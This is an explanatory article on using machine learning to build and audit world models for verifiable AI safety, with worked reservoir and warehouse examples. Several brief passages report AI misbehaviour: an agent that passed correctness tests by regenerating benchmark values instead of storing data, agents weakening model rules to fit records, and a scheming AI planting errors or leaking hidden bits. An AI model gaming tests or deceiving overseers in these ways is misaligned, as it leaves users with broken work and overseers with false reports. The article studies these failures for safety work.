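# Using machine learning to help humans build and audit world models

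## What a world model is and what oversight uses it for

A world model describes the states a part of the world can be in and how those states change, including in response to actions. Examples include a weather forecaster's equations and an epidemiologist's simulation of an outbreak. AI safety researchers want to use world models to work out what an AI system's actions would cause before anyone lets the system take them. A safety claim based on a world model can be wrong if the model is wrong, so people have to be able to check the model. A model of a power grid or a hospital soon becomes too large for a team to write or check by hand, so researchers are interested in using machine learning both to draft world models and to help people find mistakes in them.

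### States, dynamics and questions

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. Researchers in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) have since used the term for quite different things, and the Shanghai team finds no consensus on what it means. Their own definition covers only the physical world, which is a bit narrow for oversight, where people also want models of supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple (2024) gives a looser definition in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. It requires little more of a mathematical model than precise semantics that define "a state space and a dynamics".

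The state space is the set of situations the model can tell apart. The dynamics are the rule for getting from one situation to the next. In the usual notation, with $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action taken then,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

so the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action. (Nothing forces the rule to be probabilistic. It can be deterministic, or give a range of next states with no probabilities attached.) For oversight the important symbol is $a_t$. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists dependence on actions among the properties that separate a world model from a plain predictor, because it lets a user ask what would happen after a left turn instead of a right one.

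A world model also has to be a model for some purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the same Shanghai laboratory, defines a world model's role by the questions it is used to answer: what a sensor would show, what state things are in, what an action would lead to, and whether the result would count as a success or a violation. Which details matter depends on the question. For example, a model for predicting whether a pull will open a drawer can leave out the texture of the wood but has to include whether the latch is on, even though the drawer looks the same either way. So we can't judge whether a world model is good until someone names the decision that rests on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, argues that the central question for safety is whether the model is faithful enough for the decisions that follow from it, however well it predicts in the abstract.

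People easily mistake video generators, physics engines and policies for world models. A video generator can render convincing motion without responding correctly to interventions. A physics engine computes how a given state changes over time but need not infer that state. A policy, the part of an agent that picks actions, may pick good ones without predicting their effects. One program can do several of these jobs, and *Physical AI* cautions that a system's name does not establish which of them it can do.

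### Rules about outputs and rules about consequences

A reservoir holds 100 units of water and stands at 80. An AI controller sets the outlet and can release up to 10 units an hour. The operators want two rules to hold:

- The controller never commands a release above 10 units an hour.
- The reservoir does not overflow within the next 8 hours.

An engineer can check the release cap from the controller's commands alone, and a few lines of code that clip anything above 10 would enforce it on any river. That code would not stop a controller from keeping the outlet shut while water pours over the dam. The overflow rule concerns the water level, which is not one of the controller's outputs. To work out the level from a command, somebody has to state how much water comes in, and that is the start of a world model. Dalrymple likewise says that a specification about inputs and outputs is enough for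 something like adversarial robustness (small changes to an input do not flip a network's answer), but not for "any physical kind of safety".

Suppose the operators' model puts inflow at 12 units an hour at most. Write $\ell_t$ for the level after $t$ hours, $i_t$ for the inflow and $r_t$ for the release during the next hour:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + i_t - r_t, \qquad 0 \le i_t \le 12, \qquad 0 \le r_t \le 10.$$

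The overflow rule now becomes a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, expressed in the terms of the world model: $\ell_t \le 100$ for every $t$ up to 8. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how far a system meets its specification, relative to the world model. Here the whole verification fits on a line. At full release the level rises by at most $12 - 10 = 2$ units an hour, so

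$$\ell_8 \le 80 + 8 \times 2 = 96.$$

The bound covers every pattern of inflow the model allows, including those never recorded. A thousand test runs without an overflow would not give the operators that coverage.

Specifications for real systems are usually messier. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The proofs are also harder. Dalrymple plans to have AI systems search for them and attach a certificate to each one. The certificate records the argument in a form that a small, simple checker can confirm, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

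The reservoir model omits an upstream gate that can add another 8 units an hour when it opens. Inflow can then reach 20 units an hour, so the level can rise by 10 an hour even at full release, and the reservoir can be full after 2 hours. Every step of the proof still follows from the premises, and a second verifier would confirm this, but the conclusion is false. The model may also fit the operators' records perfectly if the gate stayed shut during all the years they cover.

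If the model had included the gate, the verifier would have returned no proof, because no controller with a 10-unit outlet can guarantee 8 hours without overflow unless the reservoir starts at 20 or lower ($20 + 8 \times 10 = 100$). The operators would instead have looked for a bigger outlet or for whoever runs the gate.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same failure in a warehouse. A delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts no collision there. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appeared in the training data, so no data about them supports the prediction. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified.

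In both cases the verifier checks only the model of the reservoir or warehouse. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model can run without error and still describe the wrong situation, and notes that a correct planner cannot compensate for this. Certificates do not help either, because they cover the steps of an argument but not its premises. Dalrymple relies on people to check the premises, writing that the models "must be audited by teams of humans".

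### Explicit and learned world models

What people can do in such an audit depends on the model's form. An *explicit world model* is written in a form people can read, such as equations, a causal graph or a program. The reservoir equation is explicit. A *learned world model* is stored in the weights of a trained neural network, which people cannot read directly. The operators could have made one by training a network on years of gauge readings and release commands. It might well forecast tomorrow's level better than the equation does, because it could pick up seasonal patterns that the equation leaves out.

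The gate is missing from both. In the explicit model, though, a hydrologist who knows the river can put a finger on "$i_t \le 12$" and ask where the 12 comes from. The network has no such line. (Whether hydrologists would in fact catch it is an empirical matter, and being able to read a model is some way from having checked it.)

Readable world models are hard to scale. Delgrange describes the two traditions as having opposite strengths and weaknesses. Methods that start from an explicit model and a logical specification can produce controllers that are correct by design, but they need finite models and exhaustive searches that become impractical in large, open-ended settings. Learning scales to those settings but loses the guarantees. Much of the work on machine-written world models tries to make readable models work at a scale closer to that of learned ones.

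### Six levels of world model

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (May 2024) introduced "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper sorts world models into six levels, and describing them requires two terms. A *probabilistic causal model* is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus probabilities for each effect given its causes. A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed system can do, so safety proved on the simple model also holds for the detailed one.

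| Level | World model | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None as such; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system | The data, and the system's behaviour in tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions against real outcomes, and its response to actions |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written |
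| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that domain experts audit in full | Every variable, arrow and number |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws as stated, and whether the model's terms match the things on site |
| 5 | No particular world; the safety property has to hold in all possible worlds | The specification alone |

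Much commercial simulation is now at Level 1. The driverless-car company Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for anything from an ordinary commute to a tornado or a reckless driver leaving the road. Nobody can read such a simulator, but people can test it as they would an instrument. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence of tests in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. The first checks whether the simulated world reacts differently to different actions. The next checks whether the developers have declared the conditions and length of time for which the simulator's output is valid, and whether it rejects inputs outside those limits. The last checks whether, within those limits, results in simulation track results on the road.

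Looking at the footage is a poor substitute for testing the model. When Oefinger and colleagues tried the early tests on two driving models, Vista and Epona, the one with better visual quality was worse at following the commanded actions. Two models are a small sample, but there is reason to expect the same trouble elsewhere, because simulators learn from logs of human driving. They have the least data on actions that humans rarely took, and a new driving policy may take exactly those. Engineers usually validate a conventional simulator against physics or recorded data, but a generated future has no recording to compare it with.

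At level 2, the check is a comparison with existing science. It would expose a generator that gave no weight to upstream gates, as long as some hydrologist had already published a model that included a gate. At level 3, experts go through the model itself, so the check doesn't depend on a published model, but it takes a great deal of their time. Dalrymple's programme aims at levels 2 to 4.

The reservoir model would still need an audit at Level 4. A proof from fluid mechanics could rule out an error in how the model treats flow through the outlet. But no one can derive which gates a particular river has from the laws of physics, so someone still has to survey the site. Level 5 removes the need for a model, but few rules can meet it. The overflow rule fails because in some possible world the inflow exceeds any outlet. The release cap still holds, since it does not concern the world.

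### What an audit asks

In an *audit* of a world model, people check, with or without tools, whether its content and assumptions are right for its use. In AI policy, the word also commonly refers to checks on a company and its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside experts verifying AI companies' claims about safety and security, with access to confidential information. It recommends that findings come with explicit assumptions and validity conditions and lapse when a key assumption stops holding, and this advice also applies well to audits of world models.

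An auditor can begin by checking whether the model's variables separate the situations that the specification treats differently. *Physical AI* gives the example of a valve, whose command, mechanical position and resulting flow are separate things. The reservoir equation uses one symbol, $r_t$, for all three. If the valve sticks half open when the controller commands 10 units, the model records 10 but only 5 leave the reservoir.

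The causal links come next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes learning that poor visibility goes along with collisions from knowing how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse. Reservoir operators open the outlet when the water is high, so large releases and high levels occur together in the records, and a model fitted carelessly to those records could treat releases as a cause of high levels. Accurate predictions do not show that a model's causal links are correct. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) shows that models of patients can make the same predictions but imply different harms, because they differ in causal structure that the data do not determine.

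Auditors need to know how much each number matters. The reservoir proof has less slack than it appears to, because raising the inflow from 12 to 12.5, or about 4 per cent, brings the level after 8 hours to exactly 100 and uses up the entire margin. An auditor who works this out will want to know whether 12 is an engineering limit or just the highest reading in the log. When nobody can measure an assumption directly, *Same Predictions, Different Harms* likewise recommends loosening it by a declared amount and reporting how much the answer changes. In its worked example, allowing two assumptions to fail by 0.05 each raises the worst harm compatible with the available information from 1/3 to about 0.38. Dalrymple adds that in areas such as crime or social outcomes, both the numbers and the structure of a fully transparent model can encode bias that is hard to notice.

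Questions of scope concern where and for how long the model is supposed to hold. The reservoir bound reaches 100 after 10 hours, so an operator who extends an 8-hour guarantee through a night and a morning has no guarantee. Some simplifications are also valid only for a limited time. *Physical AI* notes that a model can treat a material's properties as fixed during a short transport but not during a long heating process. *Towards Safe World Models* says a safety claim should state the domain, the threat conditions, the horizon and the model version it relies on.

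Omissions are the hardest part to audit because the model has no line for the auditor to disagree with. The best place to look for them is the boundary between the modelled part of the world and everything else. *Physical AI* singles out inputs that cross this boundary, such as heat and material passing between a container and its surroundings. For the reservoir, an auditor would ask about every way water can get in. The gate does not appear in the equation, so the auditor would have to learn of it from a map, a site visit or a call to whoever runs the river upstream.

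## The argument for world models that people can audit

The case for auditable world models rests on four claims:

1. Assurance about what an AI system's actions will cause requires a world model, because tests cover only the cases that someone tried.
2. A proof about those consequences is only as trustworthy as the world model behind it, so people have to audit the model.
3. People cannot build models of complex domains by hand, so machine learning has to help.
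4. People can still audit a model that machine learning helped to build.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes all four claims, though it doesn't number them. The first is mostly arithmetic. The second is partly logic, since a proof can't support more than its premises do, and partly an assumption that human auditors catch errors, which experiments can test. The third and fourth are empirical and depend on how fast and how faithfully people and machines write models, and on whether anyone can then find the mistakes.

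### What testing cannot reach

Regulators expect a commercial aircraft to suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion ($10^9$) flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, work out what it would take to show this by testing alone. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it runs another $n$ hours without failing is about even. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally plausible at the start. After $n$ clean hours the probability density for $\lambda$ is $n e^{-\lambda n}$, and the chance of $m$ more clean hours is

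$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-\lambda n}\, e^{-\lambda m}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m},$$

which equals one half when $m = n$. So even modest confidence in a billion clean hours takes a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once it would still take more than a century.

Regulators certify aircraft because engineers both understand and test the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if design analysis makes engineers 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, $n$ hours of operation without failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. Nobody yet understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to justify that kind of prior confidence.

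Test results also predict how a system will behave only if later conditions resemble those in the tests. A driverless car might complete a million safe miles and then meet human drivers who have got used to such cars and cut in front of them more aggressively. Adversaries make the problem worse. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

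Bloomfield and Rushby accept all the arithmetic but draw a different conclusion. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and would rather put as little trust in the AI as possible. In their designs, simpler components called guards monitor the AI and intervene when it leaves a safe region, and engineers verify the guards by conventional means. For example, an AI might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone leaves that airspace, and a conventional guidance system can then take over, so nobody has to model everything the AI might do.

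This works for the drone and looks like a better plan than a grand proof, but it still requires a world model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves hold that anything that interacts effectively with part of the world must have a model of that part. The drone's guard has a small model of where the aircraft is and how it responds to the override. A driverless car needs much more. Engineers can write down the physics of braking by hand, but the car also needs a model of what is around it now, and that usually comes from an AI perception system. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else and never correctly predicted her path, so even a flawless braking rule would have had no path to act on.

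Layered defences also assume that the layers fail independently. Two guards that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if this assumption holds. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate it, because some situations are hard for every component at once. So layered defences do not refute the first claim, but they reduce how much of the world the model has to cover. Engineers can sometimes simplify a system's environment to fit the model, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, but they cannot do this for a system that manages a supply chain.

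### What a proof leaves for people to check

A sound proof can still mislead, as the proof about the reservoir did. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to gaps between the model and the world, and between the written requirements and what people want.

Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand, without storing anything. The requirements did not include keeping whatever values clients supply, and the test workload contained only predictable ones. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to write the requirement down.

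Errors of this sort matter more as proofs become easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says that frontier models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs but can't catch a mistake in the statement being proved. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, writes in the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *Towards Safe World Models* points out that errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way a planner scores outcomes, and then persist through later updates.

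Critics agree that the approach depends on trusting the world model, and think this is a fatal flaw. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification for suitable problems, would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

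Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the limits of formal proof with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's onboard computing was free of design bugs, but the proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so eliminating every bug would leave the other 80 per cent. Dickson expects similar limits for AI, with formal verification providing, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, offers some support, finding that checks which stop short of physical trials overstate how correct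 a robot's program is.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that the guarantees concern a model. The reply is that the model has to be right without having to be exact. A model which says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct while leaving the actual temperature open, and it may not need detailed measurements of the starting conditions either. What it does need is to be a sound abstraction of the real system. Nor does a guarantee have to promise perfection, since a proof can bound the chance of a violation at, say, 1 per cent. (Dickson's evidence that advocates promise failure rates of zero comes from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they also co-wrote, explicitly allows probabilistic bounds.)

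The two sides get most specific about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs this. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone, it is enough to model whether each viral protein could let the virus in through each protein on the surface of human cells. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it errs on the side of safety.

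Ammann is right that a bound can be far easier to get than a forecast. But this bound doesn't show that a sequence is harmless unless getting through the cell membrane in this way is the only route to harm. Dickson had already pointed out that someone could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the sequence straight into a cell's DNA. As with the reservoir's upstream gate, the model may be right about every route it includes and still omit one.

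In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a way to keep the biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else, which is a much easier claim to prove. Deciding which sequences are safe is as hard as before, but a named group of people would be responsible for that decision and could explain their list.

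Hatfield-Dodds also replied to Ammann, calling it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound approximations are feasible and asking for a demonstration. The qualifier "non-vacuous" matters because a model that allows for anything is always sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it.

Ammann limits the approach to domains that have solid science and are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to tidy domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters. That seems a fair criticism of the advocacy, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that, in a domain with good science, a proof on an audited model supports more confidence than testing alone.

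### Complexity, and who writes the model

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it applies. They doubt this approach can work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems, so they turn to machine learning.

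Such systems may be too complex for people or machines to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. If the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, for instance, the guarantee weakens with every step. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow until forecasts are worthless, but bounds tend to stay useful for longer. The reservoir proof used only a ceiling on the inflow, so it didn't require a forecast of the rain over a river a month ahead, which nobody can make.

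Another argument starts from the worst scenarios for advanced AI, in which systems very reliably carry out complicated plans. Such a system would have to predict the world well, so if AI can become that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't fully support the case for auditing. The dangerous system's knowledge might sit in weights that nobody can read, so an accurate model could exist without an auditable one. The tasks also differ, because a system needs to predict only one route well to cause harm, whereas a safety proof has to bound all of them.

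Dickson grants that AI will help with proofs, but objects that the hard parts are modelling and specification, which come before the proofs. Human experts have already put millions of hours into these, and an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. Dickson therefore expects major help to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late.

That forecast from 2024 has held up only in part. AI agents already write useful formal models. *Specula* (2026), a paper on modelling system software in the specification language TLA+, cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote models that ran, captured the essential behaviour and reproduced known bugs in five real systems. But it finds that such models often omit important behaviours and allow states that the system never reaches. The omissions are worse for safety because a proof about the model doesn't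 cover the behaviours it leaves out, whereas impossible states mostly cause false alarms. *Specula* adds that an agent rewarded for matching a system's recorded behaviour may weaken the model's rules until the records fit.

Dickson was right, though, about where the difficulty lies. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gave AI agents real software issues to fix. Agents that first wrote their own formal specification did no better. When the researchers gave them a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85.0 per cent to between 94.0 and 96.2, depending on the verification tool. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to look at, but the specification itself added another 6.9 percentage points on average. These specifications describe what code should do, which is a smaller task than describing how a river or a hospital behaves. The evidence on models of the physical world is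 thinner. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but the study did not establish whether their meaning was correct.

So machine learning clearly makes models faster to write, but the evidence that it makes them correct is much weaker. The third claim also has a gap in its logic, because people who can't model a domain by hand could keep AI out of decisions there. Machine learning "has to" help only if they want AI in those domains anyway. One of Ammann's readers asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used advanced AI only where they could verify its answers formally, which is hard to estimate.

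### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to keep a machine-made model readable. A language model can write it as a program, which is likely to be readable because the language model learned from code that humans wrote. Or a learning algorithm can infer candidate theories from data, provided that each theory can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss. Delgrange proposes that agents build a symbolic abstraction of a predictive model while learning it, and cites early work that measures the error between the model and its abstraction.

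Building world models that people can audit is not yet routine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says they "remain challenging to construct". *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) argues that learned world models have made the least progress on verifiability. It favors deploying a model that covers a modest range and reliably refuses to answer outside it, rather than one that is more accurate on average but can't detect when it is outside its range.

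People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection themselves: a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest keeping the readability and giving up the precise prediction. The world model specifies a set $B$ of ways a person might behave, and the verifier has to show that the safety specification holds for every one of them:

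$$\Pr\nolimits_b(\text{violation}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } b \in B.$$

Each behaviour $b$ may involve chance, but the model doesn't say how likely one behaviour is compared with another. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at up to 2 metres a second and can stop within one second. The specification forbids contact with a worker while the robot is moving. A predictive model would have to include where workers usually walk and how often they look where they are going. The set-based model assumes only that a worker moves at up to 2 metres a second, in any direction. While the robot is stopping, the gap between them can shrink by at most $2 + 2 = 4$ metres, so a robot that starts to brake before anyone comes within 4 metres meets the specification. The proof holds even if workers stumble or turn back, and the only assumption about workers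 that an auditor has to check is their maximum speed.

The auditor should question the assumed worker speed, because workers sometimes run. At 6 metres a second the safe distance becomes 8 metres, and in a busy aisle the robot may never move. The set of worker speeds the model allows must be large enough for the proof to be true but small enough for the robot to be useful, and choosing it takes knowledge of the warehouse.

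The method suits cases where people affect the system through something with a physical limit, or where there are enough people for their individual choices to average out. A grid operator can work out an upper limit on a town's electricity demand without knowing who is about to boil a kettle. Ammann accepts that the method fits poorly where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

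The approach has most trouble when the AI talks to people. A reader asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology. A person might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, so a sound set $B$ would have to include almost every possibility, leaving the verifier able to prove almost nothing. Ammann's post partly answers a related worry, that an AI could use its answers to cause hidden effects, by restricting the message. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. Another reader extended this into a crude model of people, in which nobody falls for a manipulation of fewer than $N$ bits. As the same reader admitted, nobody knows a good value for $N$, and an AI might leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. Also, few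 requests to a language model have a unique, provable answer.

The fourth claim is also in tension with the third. Ammann wants human experts to write the model with AI assistance, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put errors into the model if it did all the work. But machine learning was brought in because the models had become too large for people to write. If people must still read and understand every part, their reading speed limits the size of the model. Reading is usually quicker than writing, but nobody can tell from first principles how much quicker it is when the reader must also catch mistakes.

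### Does every safety strategy assume as much?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if the world is too complex to model, that is a problem for any safety strategy. Every strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

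Every strategy assumes something, but some assume much more than others. The guard on the drone assumes that the drone's navigation and guidance systems work. The check on viral proteins assumes a complete list of the ways a DNA sequence can hurt someone. Engineers can write down both assumptions, but the second is far more likely to be false. Ammann says only that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other strategies. It may need them for a virus even if it doesn't for a power grid.

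An assumption can be written down and still be false or impractical to check. The reservoir model included the explicit assumption that inflow never exceeds 12 units an hour, and the gate made that false. "The two guards fail independently" is easy to write, but no feasible amount of testing would confirm it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying what a system assumes about its environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering it. They are describing conventional systems, whose engineers have decades of practice at identifying such assumptions.

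People also write down only the assumptions they notice. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can in general certify that a model of an open, changing world includes everything important. That would require a complete description of the relevant conditions, which would itself be the perfect model they were checking for. A long, tidy list of assumptions can therefore give auditors more confidence than it should.

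Explicit assumptions are still worth having, because people can monitor them. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring the important ones and tracking versions, since an assumption can be true at first and fail later. Their example is a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it less memory. If the model includes the memory requirement, an engineer can recheck it after each update. Similarly, the reservoir's operators could have put a gauge on the river, with an alarm set at 12 units an hour. The alarm would have gone off when the gate opened, though it would not have corrected their proof. With the water at 80, they would have had about two hours to find out why the alarm had gone off.

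## How language models write world models as programs

A language model can draft an explicit world model in minutes by writing it as a program, called a *code world model*. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from asking a language model directly what an action would lead to, which uses the language model itself as a learned world model. Anyone can rerun a program and get the same answer.

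(The name has other uses. In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) a coding agent keeps the state of a game world in code while a video model draws the pictures. A team at Meta gave the same name to a language model that it trained to predict what Python programs do when they run.)

### Propose, test, repair

Most systems that write code world models follow some version of this loop:

1. Collect records of what happened, each with a state, an action and the next state, plus a written description or rulebook if one exists.
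2. Ask a language model for a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Run the program on every recorded state and action, and compare its output with what happened.
4. Send the mismatches and any error messages back to the language model and ask for a revision.
5. Stop when the program matches every record or the budget runs out, and keep the candidate with the best score.
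6. Give that program to a planner, a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the model before choosing one. The chosen actions produce new records, and the loop can start again.

Suppose the reservoir's operators hand over their gauge readings and release commands. A plausible first draft is the equation they already had:

```python
def step(level, inflow, release):
    return level + inflow - release
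```

During one storm in the log, the level was 97, 12 units flowed in and the operators released 5. The program predicts a level of 104, but the gauge read 100 because the other 4 units spilled over the dam. The language model therefore changes the last line to `return min(100, level + inflow - release)`, and the program now fits every record. But this change makes the overflow rule useless. The rule says that the level must never exceed 100, and in the new program it can't, whatever the controller does. Someone has to notice this and restate the rule in terms of spilled water, because the loop only compares the program with the records and has no step that checks the safety specification.

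Agreement with the records also can't be the only test of the program itself, because a program that stored every record in a table would pass it and be useless for anything new. One remedy is to hold back some records, $D_{\text{val}}$, and choose the program $M$ with the smallest average error on them:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_{M}\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in D_{\text{val}}} d\big(M(s,a),\,s'\big),$$

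where $d$ measures how far a predicted state is from the recorded one. The other remedy charges for complexity:

$$\hat M = \arg\min_{M}\;\big[-\log p(D\mid M) + \lambda\,|M|\big].$$

The first term is small when the program gives high probability to what happened, $|M|$ is the program's length, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for extra length. A table of stored records fits perfectly but is so long that it scores poorly overall.

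### From box puzzles to Atari

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that uses GPT-4 to write a program modelling its world, and tested it in small simulated worlds. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent had a working program after its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included Sokoban, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because a version that used GPT-4 to choose each move directly could solve only about 15 per cent of basic levels. The agent also worked in a variant to which the researchers had added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. In AlfWorld, a simulated household with fridges and stoves, the programs grew to more than 250 lines.

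WorldCoder also requires the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must imply that some sequence of actions reaches the goal, as well as fit the records. For example, an agent that has to open a door with a key it has not yet found might write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. This is false, but it sends the agent towards the key, and the agent corrects the program when later records contradict it. Without this requirement, the agent achieved nothing in AlfWorld. Optimism is a sensible way to explore, but it is awkward in a model meant for oversight, because some lines are optimistic guesses that look exactly like the tested ones. An auditor would probably prefer a program that assumes the worst where it has no records.

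Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) organised the revisions as a tree in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. At each branch, their software has the language model write a new continuation of a partial program, improve one that got a record wrong, or fix one that crashed. It explores promising branches more. They tested this on 18 standard control environments, usually with a written description and ten recorded episodes. With GPT-4 Turbo, the programs had an accuracy of 0.91 in environments with discrete actions and 0.40 in those with continuous actions, such as simulated walking robots.

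Planning went worse than those scores suggest. On a scale where 0 is acting at random and 1 is planning with the true environment, the same programs reached 0.81 and 0.26. In a small game about fighting monsters, a program with an accuracy of 0.71 gave a planning score of 0.31, while one with 0.64 did no better than random moves. Only a perfect program reached 1. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the ends of episodes. These are rare in the records, especially successful ones, so a program can get them wrong with little loss of accuracy, which leaves the planner without the reward it should aim for. Accidents are also rare in most records, so a model meant for safety can score well on accuracy and still be wrong about the events it most needs to predict.

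Both systems produce one block of code. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the job into hundreds of small programs, each containing one rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Their software turns each rule into a probability distribution $p_i$ over the next observation $o_{t+1}$, given the observations and actions so far, and multiplies them together:

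$$p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}.$$

The software fits the weights $\theta_i$ to the records and deletes rules whose weight falls too low. A rule that doesn't cover some quantity assigns equal probability to every value of that quantity, so the other rules determine the prediction.

When a player stands against a wall and pushes left, a movement rule might give probability 0.8 to moving and 0.2 to staying put, while a wall rule gives 0.1 and 0.9. The weights used to combine these probabilities appear in neither rule. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.08 for moving and 0.18 for staying, so the player stays put with probability 0.69. If fitting raises the wall rule's weight to 2, the products become 0.008 and 0.162, and the probability of staying rises to 0.95.

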